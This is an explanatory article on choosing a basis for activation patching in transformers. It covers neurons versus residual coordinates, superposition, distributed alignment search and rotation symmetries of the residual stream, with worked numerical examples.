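# Choosing a basis for activation patching: neurons, residual coordinates and learned features

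## What does activation patching measure, and where does a basis come in?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the value that part had on a different input, and records how the output changes. The technique is standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside trained networks explain what they do. Researchers also call it interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation, sometimes with small differences in meaning.

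Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list patching sites that range from the whole state at one layer and token position down to a single unit. They advise starting with large sites and then moving to smaller ones. Patching only part of a state requires choosing how to divide the vector, which patching the whole state does not.

### The parts of a transformer

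Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position, with each layer adding its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the sum of the layer outputs so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

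Each layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as follows, leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn(h) is the attention output. Attention mostly moves information between positions: it combines material from the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the stream at the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, in two stages:

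m = σ(W₁h′ + b₁)

MLP(h′) = W₂m + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the residual stream to a longer vector, typically four times as long, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The entries of m are the MLP hidden activations. The down-projection W₂ maps m back to the length of the residual stream to give the MLP output. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, compute m with an extra gating step.

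So the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output are all vectors in the same space. The hidden activations m are in a separate, larger space and affect the rest of the model only through W₂. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that any change to m that W₂ maps to zero leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

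### One patch, step by step

A common example uses a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Which internal activations carry the difference? Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe an experiment with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation at a chosen place, such as the MLP output of one layer at one token. This is the source run.
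2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" without touching it and record the logits. This is the base run.
3. Repeat the base run, but overwrite the activation at the chosen place with the stored one. Everything downstream now computes with the replacement.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). Zhang and Nanda put the patch's effect on a scale set by the two unaltered runs:

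effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

For example, if LD is 5 in the source run, −3 in the base run and 3 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The patch has moved LD three quarters of the way from its base value ("Rome") to its source value ("Paris"). An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change LD. The effect is negative if the patch moves LD away from the source value, and above 1 if it moves LD past that value.

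*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with a slightly longer prompt. Copying the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" into the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

The difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits has two advantages over the probability of "Paris". First, it is unaffected by components that raise every city's logit equally, which don't help the model tell the two landmarks apart. Second, layers add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount regardless of the other contributions. Probabilities lack this property. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However,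 a patch that only damages the model tends to lower the "Rome" logit, which raises the difference even though the patch added no information about Paris. They therefore recommend checking the individual logits as well.

A patching result applies only to what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt names the Colosseum and the other names the Louvre, the landmark differs. If both name the Colosseum but only one is in Italian, the language differs. If one ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", the difference is which fact about the landmark the model has to retrieve. The same activation can matter for one of these contrasts and not for another.

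The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Paris". Copying the other way tests whether the original activation is necessary for "Paris" in the Eiffel Tower run. The two tests can give different results. If two components must both carry the Paris information to produce "Paris", copying in only one doesn't change the output, but corrupting either one is enough to lose the answer. If either component is sufficient alone, copying in one produces "Paris", but corrupting only one doesn't remove it.

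### Testing a hypothesis about a variable

Besides locating relevant information, researchers often want to test whether an activation holds a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses that example. The base prompt is 17 + 25, where the ones column gives 12 and the carry is 1. The source prompt is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. Column addition on the base prompt with the carry forced to 0 gives 32 instead of 42. So if a set of activations holds the carry, copying them from the source run into the base run should make the model answer 32.

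Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches, over many pairs of base and source prompts, after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesised variable predicts. Each pair counts as either a success or a failure, whereas the logit difference varies continuously. Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs in which the model gets either prompt wrong without intervention, so their score covers only prompts that the model already answers correctly.

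In the addition example, the residual stream at the second number very likely encodes the number itself as well as the carry. Copying the whole vector would copy 47 too, and the answer could then change for reasons unrelated to carrying. To test the carry alone, the experimenter has to replace one part of the vector and keep the rest.

### Whole vectors, directions and coordinates

A basis is the set of directions used to write a vector as a list of numbers. Replacing a whole vector doesn't require choosing a basis, because replacing every entry gives h_source in any of them. The choice matters when we replace only some of the entries, because the basis determines what those entries are.

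The simplest partial patch acts along a single direction. Let v be a unit vector, meaning a vector of length 1. The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. Makelov and colleagues give the patched activation as

new h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The new vector has the source run's value along v and keeps the base run's values in every direction perpendicular to v. If the two runs agree along v, the bracket is zero and the patch does nothing. For a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions, the patch adds one such term per direction. If the directions span the whole space, this is the same as patching the whole vector.

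Patching a single coordinate is the special case in which v is a coordinate axis, with a 1 in one entry and 0 everywhere else. The formula then overwrites that entry and leaves the others alone. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes unit-by-unit patching as subspace patching along the coordinate axes. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, instead learns which directions to patch.

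If h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (4, 5), patching the first coordinate gives (4, 1), while patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives (5, 4). Both are valid patches that transfer one number out of two, but they pass different vectors to the rest of the network. An experimenter who reports the effect of patching "one dimension" therefore also needs to report which direction was patched, because the result depends on it.

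Mueller and colleagues cite the argument that patching is better than cruder interventions, such as adding noise, because it only sets components to values they actually take on some input. Patching only part of a vector can lose this advantage, because the resulting combination of patched and unpatched values may not occur on any input. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple example. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, with the source at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r), then patching the first coordinate produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. The experimenter has to check whether the network treats such a vector normally.

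### Two meanings of "neuron"

Researchers use "neuron" in two senses, so readers need to know which one is meant to tell which basis an experiment used. For some, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP, one entry of m. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) come close to this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they typically reserve the word for directions that the architecture makes special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately. But Mueller and colleagues state in a footnote that they mean "a single dimension of any hidden vector", whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Grant and colleagues also treat neuron patching and coordinate patching as the same thing.

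The abstract of *MIB* compares sparse autoencoder features with "neurons" and finds the features no better. The "neurons" in this comparison are entries of the residual stream and of attention-head outputs. Unlike MLP hidden units, these entries have not just passed through an entry-by-entry nonlinearity. A reader who takes "neurons" to mean MLP hidden units will therefore misread the result, which need not hold for those units.

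From here on, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, taken after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. A residual coordinate is one entry of the residual stream, or of an attention or MLP output that the model adds to it. Where a paper uses "neuron" for any entry of any vector, we will say so.

### Why a unit may not stand for one thing

Many coordinates do not track a single recognisable property of the input, so they are not the obvious units to patch. A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, such as city names and date formats. For neurons, Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on the activation influence the model's behaviour for more than one of the concepts. Overwriting a polysemantic unit can therefore transfer information about several concepts at once.

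One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

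The price is interference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out what happens when one reads feature i by projecting onto its direction wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

Here xᵢ is the true strength of feature i, and the sum is leakage from the other features. In the pentagon, a neighbouring feature at full strength adds about 0.31 to the reading, because neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If features are rarely active together, the leakage is usually small enough to tolerate.

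Superposition and polysemanticity are related but distinct, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses. Two features in two dimensions, both at 45 degrees to the axes, involve no superposition, but each coordinate responds to both features. Rotating the axes can make each coordinate respond to only one feature. No rotation can do this for five features in two dimensions, because there are more features than axes. Superposition has been demonstrated directly in toy networks, but how far large language models rely on it remains unsettled, and Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's hypotheses.

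Superposition is the main reason to patch units other than coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Those directions can then be used as the units to patch.

### From causal effect to the model's own variables

Neurons, residual coordinates, learned directions and dictionary features are therefore all candidates, and one can patch any of them and measure an effect. Mueller and colleagues call the choice among them "hotly debated". The underlying question is whether a unit with a causal effect corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation.

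Makelov and colleagues spell out what would have to be true for patching to settle this by itself: the patch should work if and only if the patched subspace faithfully represents the concept in the model's computation. Both halves of that condition are open to doubt. A direction can carry the right variable and still show no effect when patched, because the model holds a second copy elsewhere or because a normally idle component takes over. And if the output does change as expected, this shows that the altered vector was able to cause the change, but not that the model ordinarily produces its answer through that unit.

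## Why can patching a coordinate and patching a direction disagree?

A coordinate patch and a direction patch disagree when the network stores its variables along directions that don't line up with the coordinates. Overwriting one coordinate then changes several variables, each by the wrong amount. This can happen even in two dimensions.

### A rotated pair of variables

Suppose a layer holds two variables, a and b, in a vector with two entries:

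h = (a + b, a − b)/√2

The variable a lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and b along (1, −1)/√2. The two directions are perpendicular and at 45 degrees to the axes. Taking the dot product of h with each direction recovers a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

Let the base run have a = 1 and b = 0, and the source run a = 3 and b = 0. Their activation vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (3, 3)/√2. A patch that transfers a should set a to 3 and leave b at 0.

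Overwriting the first coordinate gives (3, 1)/√2, which means a = 2 and b = 1. This makes only half the intended change to a and also changes b, which was 0 in both runs. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 gives (3, 3)/√2, so a = 3 and b = 0, as intended.

The error in b can matter a lot if a later layer applies a threshold to it. Suppose the output y is a when b is at most 0.5, and a − 4 when b is larger. The last column below uses the same scale as before, where 0 is the base output and 1 is the source output.

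| Run | a | b | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| First coordinate patched | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Second coordinate patched | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 patched | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The layer stores a equally in both coordinates, and b is unrelated to the difference between the two inputs. A researcher who patched only the coordinates would wrongly conclude that the first one works against the source answer and the second one supports it.

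The size of the error depends on the angle θ between the patched direction and the direction of a. The patch changes a by cos²θ times the intended amount and b by sin θ cos θ times that amount. At 45 degrees, both change by half the intended amount. At 10 degrees, a changes by 97 per cent of the intended amount, but b still changes by 17 per cent of it. In a long vector, patching a single coordinate may transfer almost none of the intended change. If a has equal weight on all 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream, patching one coordinate makes 1/4,096 of the change, and patching half of them makes half of it.

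A patch works when its direction matches the one the network uses, so patching a direction is not better in general than patching a coordinate. If the layer had stored the variables as h = (a, b), patching the first coordinate would give a = 3 and b = 0, while patching along the diagonal would give a = 2 and b = 1.

As with the disc described earlier, a coordinate patch can also produce a vector that never occurs naturally. Suppose a ranges from 0 to 3 and b independently ranges from 0 to 1. The natural vectors then fill a rectangle tilted at 45 degrees. Patching the second coordinate in the example sets b to −1, which moves the vector outside that rectangle. Grant and colleagues prove that, over enough pairs of runs, coordinate patches produce such vectors for every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes. By the same reasoning, patches along rotated directions produce only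 natural vectors if the natural vectors fill a box with its sides parallel to those directions.

### What a linear readout keeps constant

If everything after the patch is linear, the two kinds of patch only divide up a fixed total differently. Let the output be y = w·h for some fixed vector w, and let Δ = h_source − h_base. Patching along a unit vector v adds (v·Δ)v to the base vector, so it changes the output by

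effect of v = (v·Δ)(w·v)

Now take an orthonormal basis, meaning n perpendicular unit vectors v₁ to vₙ in a space of n dimensions, and add up the effects of patching along each one separately:

Σ (vᵢ·Δ)(w·vᵢ) = w·Δ

The sum is the dot product of w and Δ written out in that basis, so it has the same value in every orthonormal basis. It equals the effect of patching the whole vector.

Without the threshold, the example becomes y = a, with w = (1, 1)/√2, Δ = (√2, √2) and a total effect of 2. Patching the coordinates one at a time gives effects of 1 and 1, while patching along the directions of a and b gives 2 and 0. The same network can therefore be correctly described as having two equally important units in the first basis, or one unit that accounts for the whole effect in the second.

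If the output is b instead, the total effect is 0, because b doesn't differ between the runs. Patching along the direction of a or b also has an effect of 0, but the coordinate patches have effects of +1 and −1. Those two effects could easily be mistaken for two parts of the network opposing each other, even though the difference between the inputs doesn't affect the output.

For a linear readout, some basis always puts the whole effect on one unit. If v₁ points along w, every other basis vector is perpendicular to w and has no effect. Another basis spreads the same total effect evenly over all n units. So whether a unit is important or a mechanism is sparse (involves few units) depends on both the network and the basis. A small number of important units is also weak evidence for a basis if the researcher chose that basis to make the number small.

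Michael Jordan's chapter on linear algebra in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) explains that if we know how a linear system responds to each vector of a basis, we can calculate its response to any other vector. In patching, dividing each coordinate's effect by the change in that coordinate gives the corresponding entry of w, as long as the coordinate did change. From w, we can calculate the effect of a patch along any direction without running that patch.

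Nonlinear steps break this additive rule. With the threshold in place, the two coordinate patches change y by −3 and +1, which add up to −2, while patching the whole vector changes y by +2. The coordinate results no longer determine the effect of a direction patch, so the researcher has to run that patch too. In a transformer, the additive rule holds roughly for a patched vector's direct contribution to the logits, but it can fail for effects that pass through later attention and MLP layers.

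### Overlapping directions

The directions of a and b were perpendicular, but a network that stores more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular. Even two overlapping directions cause trouble. Let a layer store x along d₁ = (1, 0) and y along d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that

h = x·d₁ + y·d₂

Suppose x = 1 in both runs, while y is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. The base vector is (1, 0) and the source vector is (1.6, 0.8). Since x is the same in both, patching x should do nothing.

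The projection of the base vector on d₁ is 1, and that of the source vector is 1.6, because d₂ has a component of 0.6 along d₁. Patching the projection therefore gives (1.6, 0), which corresponds to x = 1.6 and y = 0. The patch has changed x, even though x was the same in the base and the source, and has failed to transfer the source's value of y.

The mistake was to use d₁ for two different jobs. It is the right direction for writing x, because adding a multiple of d₁ changes x and leaves y alone. It is the wrong direction for reading x, because the projection on d₁ also picks up part of y. A reading direction for x has to give 1 on d₁ and 0 on d₂, and r₁ = (1, −0.75) does so. For y, the reading direction is r₂ = (0, 1.25). A correct patch of x reads with r₁ and writes with d₁:

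new h = h_base + (r₁·h_source − r₁·h_base)d₁

Here r₁·h is 1 in both runs, so the patch does nothing, as it should. Patching y the same way adds d₂ and gives (1.6, 0.8), the source vector.

Using the reading direction for both reading and writing doesn't work either. If only x differs, by 1, then patching the projection on r₁, scaled to unit length, changes x by 1 but also lowers y by 0.6. One direction can be used cleanly for both only if it is perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other variables.

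Each unit in a network has separate weights for reading and writing. Jordan's chapter describes an incoming weight vector, whose dot product with the input the unit computes, and an outgoing weight vector, which the unit multiplies by its activation and adds to the next layer. For a neuron in a transformer, these are a row of W₁ and a column of W₂, which need not be parallel.

Grant and colleagues patch h by multiplying it by an invertible matrix W, overwriting some entries of the result and multiplying by W⁻¹ to return to the original space. The rows of W are the reading directions, and the columns of W⁻¹ are the writing directions. The two sets are the same if W is a rotation but can differ otherwise, so the method can handle overlapping directions like d₁ and d₂.

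However, an n-by-n matrix has only n rows, so it can't give each feature its own reading direction when there are more than n features. With the five features in two dimensions described earlier, any fixed reading direction for one feature must pick up some of the others.

### The argument for distributed representation

Paul Smolensky argued in a 1986 chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models, that a network's concepts need not correspond to single units, since a unit can help represent many concepts and a concept can involve many units. He therefore identified concepts with "patterns", or linear combinations of units, and proposed that looking at the activations in a basis other than the units could make the concepts visible. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to patching in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s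 "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, where they argue that a method that assumes each neuron has a separate causal role will miss variables the network stores in this distributed way. The argument is about what networks can do, so it doesn't establish that any particular network stores a given variable along a rotated direction, or identify which direction to patch.

### Distributed alignment search

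Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed to find the directions by training. They introduce the method, distributed alignment search (DAS), with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

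The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. To test whether it holds p and q as separate variables before combining them, we can patch the value of p from a source run with p = 1 and q = 1 into a base run with p = 0 and q = 1. This should change the base run's output to "true". But overwriting h₁ with its source value gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, replacing the base vector's first entry with the source's, and rotating the result forward again gives "true".

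The coordinate patch of p fails on only this pair out of the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 15/16, compared with 16/16 for the rotated patch. Even one failure rules out an exact match between h₁ and p. A researcher who had tried only the coordinates would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't represent p and q separately.

In this network the angle is known in advance. For a trained network, DAS has to learn the rotation:

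1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables. Choose the variable to test, a place in the network, and a number k of dimensions for the variable to occupy.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Its rows are perpendicular unit vectors, so Rh lists the coordinates of h in a rotated basis.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activations. Overwrite the first k entries of Rh_base with those of Rh_source, then rotate the result back and let the network finish the base run.
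4. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with the chosen variable set to the value it has on the source input. The algorithm's answer is the counterfactual label, which is the answer the network should now give if the hypothesis is right.
5. Compare the network's output with the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs.

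As an equation, step 3 is

new h = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix and D has a 1 in each of the first k diagonal places and 0 everywhere else. If R is the identity matrix, this is ordinary coordinate patching. The loss that training minimises is the average over pairs of

−log p(counterfactual label)

where p is the probability that the patched network gives to the label. This is the cross-entropy loss, and it is small when the network gives the expected answer with high confidence. The learned rows of R need not mean anything one by one. When k is greater than 1, only the subspace that the first k rows span matters, since rotating those rows among themselves leaves the patch unchanged.

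*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS on questions about months in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the base prompt asks for two months after April, and the source prompt asks for six months after October. If the variable under test is the starting month, the counterfactual label is December, because the patched model should count two months on from October. The base prompt's own answer is June and the source prompt's is April, so the patch can't succeed by copying the source run's answer.

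Training determines the rotation, but the researcher still has to choose where to patch and how large a subspace to use. Feucht and colleagues trained DAS with every subspace size from 1 up to 8 or 16 dimensions, depending on the task, and kept the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) makes the size learnable too, using a mask whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the token positions and the subspace based on a description of the concept.

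All these versions use supervised training, which selects the subspace because patching it produces the expected answers. Success is therefore less surprising than it would be for a direction chosen in advance. Makelov and colleagues argue that such success can be misleading, which Wu and colleagues dispute.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task from research on relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the label is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer network until it answered every training and test example correctly, including examples built from vectors it had never seen.

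One natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. To test it, the researchers patched in one or both of these results from other inputs. For example, suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the left-hand result comes from (C, D, E, E). The left pair now counts as different and the right pair still counts as equal, so the answer should change from "true" to "false".

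The table compares DAS with two ways of assigning variables to coordinates. One tries blocks of adjacent coordinates and keeps the best block. The other replaces the rotation learned by DAS with the closest arrangement of the original coordinates. The scores are the best interchange intervention accuracies in the first hidden layer, where guessing would score about 0.5.

| Hypothesised variable | DAS | Best block of coordinates | Coordinates closest to DAS |
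|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality results | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality result only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Patching in the rotated basis made the network behave exactly as the algorithm predicts, while patching coordinates often did not. The coordinates here are outputs of a ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero, so they correspond to neurons in a transformer rather than residual coordinates. A variable can therefore be spread over several units even where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

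The gap in the first row is partly due to how thoroughly the researchers searched. Their block search, which they call "brute force", covered only adjacent coordinates. It missed better choices, since the arrangement derived from DAS scored higher, at 0.73. Some other set of coordinates might do better still. The DAS scores are also the best of three training runs, measured on the pairs used for training.

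The perfect score came from using eight dimensions for each equality result in a layer of 16 units, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. With two dimensions per result the score was 0.97, and with one it was 0.88. Even one learned direction per result therefore scored higher than either coordinate method.

DAS scored between 0.51 and 0.67 for both equality results in the second hidden layer, and between 0.49 and 0.53 in the third. The two results are therefore available as separate variables early in the network but not later, which fits an algorithm that then combines them.

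DAS stayed near chance when the hypothesised variable was the identity of the first object. Geiger and colleagues also looked for that identity inside the subspace for the left equality result, by training a second rotation within it, and again scored about 0.5. They concluded that the subspace holds the relation between the two objects and not the objects themselves. They ran the same check on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so its perfect patching score had not been enough to distinguish the relation from the pair of words.

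As a control, they ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the accuracy of the patches in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-entry input. A large enough space contains many random directions, and DAS can find some that happen to change the output in the right way. This is less of a worry for the equality networks, which have 16 or 32 units per layer, than for models with thousands of dimensions.

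## Does the transformer architecture single out any coordinates?

Patching coordinates gave misleading answers in the rotated examples above, but it would still be a sensible default if the transformer architecture gave coordinates a special role. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training treats it differently from a rotated one. We can test the architecture by rotating the activation vector at a site in the network and checking whether some change to the neighbouring weights restores exactly the same function. If this works for every rotation, the architecture gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates at that site.

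*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) illustrates the test with word embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹ changes the model's coordinates but not its output.

### Rotating the residual stream

The same argument works for the whole residual stream. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose undoes it, so RᵀR = I. To rotate the stream, we change the weights as follows:

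1. Replace every embedding e with Re.
2. Replace every matrix that reads from the stream, such as W₁, with W₁Rᵀ.
3. Replace every matrix that writes to the stream, such as W₂, with RW₂, and rotate any bias added to the stream in the same way.
4. Replace the matrix U that converts the final vector into logits with URᵀ.

Leaving normalisation aside for now, suppose the stream entering an MLP layer is Rh instead of h. The layer computes W₁RᵀRh = W₁h, so its hidden activations m are the same as before. It then writes RW₂m, and the stream becomes

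Rh + RW₂m = R(h + W₂m)

This is the original stream, rotated. Attention layers work the same way, so the stream stays rotated through every layer. At the end, URᵀRh = Uh, so the logits are unchanged.

The effect of patching a coordinate can depend on the choice of basis, even when that choice makes no difference to the function the network computes. For the layer that stored two variables as h = (a + b, a − b)/√2, the orthogonal matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 turns h into (a, b). If the later weights compensate, the original and transformed networks give the same output on every input. Yet in the example with the threshold, patching the first coordinate has an effect of −1.5 in the original network and 1 in the transformed one.

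Direction patches avoid this problem as long as the direction rotates with the stream. Patching along Rv in the rotated network gives R times the vector that patching along v gives in the original. DAS searches over all rotations, so it has the same subspaces available in both networks.

The symmetry doesn't make all directions equivalent. Each row of U is the direction that most increases one token's logit, and these directions matter whatever basis we use. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes the final readout as supplying privileged directions in an otherwise arbitrary space. These directions come from the learned weights, and nothing in the architecture aligns them with the coordinate axes.

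### Normalisation

Transformers usually normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since a rotation preserves length, rms(Rh) = rms(h), and the division commutes with the rotation. Multiplication by the gains doesn't, because they stretch the vector by different amounts along different coordinate axes. But the next operation is always a matrix multiplication, so we can fold the gains into that matrix. For an MLP, this means replacing W₁ with W₁diag(g), where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains, and setting all the gains to 1. This leaves the function unchanged, and the rotation argument then applies.

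LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned offset. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). We can do this earlier by subtracting the mean from each embedding and from each layer's output to the residual stream. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with gains and an offset, and we can fold the offset into the next layer's bias. Even without this conversion, mean subtraction singles out only the all-ones direction, which is not a coordinate axis.

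A stricter definition of the symmetry gives a different answer. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) keeps the gains as separate parameters, which restricts the possible orthogonal changes of basis. For RMSNorm, the only changes still possible are reordering the coordinates and flipping the signs of any of them, provided no two coordinates have identical gains in every normalisation layer. Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. For LayerNorm, the coordinates can be reordered, but their signs can only be flipped all at once.

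Sweeney's definition is the right one for moving a list of coordinates between models without changing how they store their gains. The gains are weaker evidence about which units the model computes with, because folding them into the next matrix changes neither the stream nor the output. Even the smaller symmetry makes coordinate numbers arbitrary. As Sweeney points out, coordinate 17 in one model can equal minus coordinate 203 in another model that computes the same function.

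Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the full rotation symmetry on a 200-million-parameter model. They trained it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, then multiplied the model's weights by a random rotation and its transpose as described above. The loss rose very slightly on average, much less than it varies between models trained from different random starting weights. Rounding errors therefore don't create a meaningful dependence on the basis when the model runs.

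### SliceGPT

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this symmetry to compress language models. It first converts LayerNorm to RMSNorm by folding the mean subtraction and the gains into the adjacent weight matrices. It then rotates the stream so that its coordinates are principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Neither step changes the model's function. Finally, it deletes the coordinates with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

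Deleting a quarter of the dimensions raised perplexity on a standard text dataset from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2 70B and from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. A good basis for deleting dimensions can thus be very different from the one in which a model stores its weights. But principal components aren't necessarily the model's variables, since a direction with little variation can still carry something important on a few inputs.

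The best rotation also differed from layer to layer, so Ashkboos and colleagues gave each block its own rotation and added a matrix to the residual connection to convert between successive bases. Before the deletions, the network still computed the same function. This means that although a coordinate keeps its number from one layer to the next in an ordinary transformer, an equivalent network can use unrelated coordinates at each layer.

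All of this concerns the functions that a transformer's weights can express. Training can still favour particular coordinates, for example because the optimiser adjusts each weight separately.

### Why MLP hidden units are different

For the hidden activations m = σ(W₁h + b₁), the rotation argument fails. We can easily undo a rotation of m by replacing W₂ with W₂Rᵀ. But the MLP also has to produce Rm in the first place, and the only weights available for this come before the nonlinearity. Rotating those weights works only if

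σ(Rx) = Rσ(x)

for every input x to the nonlinearity. This is false for most rotations. Take ReLU, x = (1, −1) and an anticlockwise rotation of 45 degrees. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone.

*GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that the same problem arises in SwiGLU, the gated MLP used in Llama models. One set of weights computes a gate, another computes a value, and the layer multiplies the two entry by entry. A rotation commutes with neither the nonlinearity in the gate nor the multiplication. To use rotated hidden activations, Bento and Seabra had to leave the rotation in the model as an extra operation, which made the MLP 3 to 5 per cent slower in their measurements.

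A researcher can patch a rotated subspace of m, as DAS does, but the rotated coordinates aren't the hidden units of any equivalent MLP of the same form.

Some freedom remains. We can always reorder the hidden units by reordering the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ together. Any rescaling depends on the nonlinearity:

- With ReLU, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x).
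- With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, this identity fails and only reordering is left, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*.
- With SwiGLU, we can rescale the value part of a unit and compensate in its outgoing weights while leaving the gate fixed, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out.

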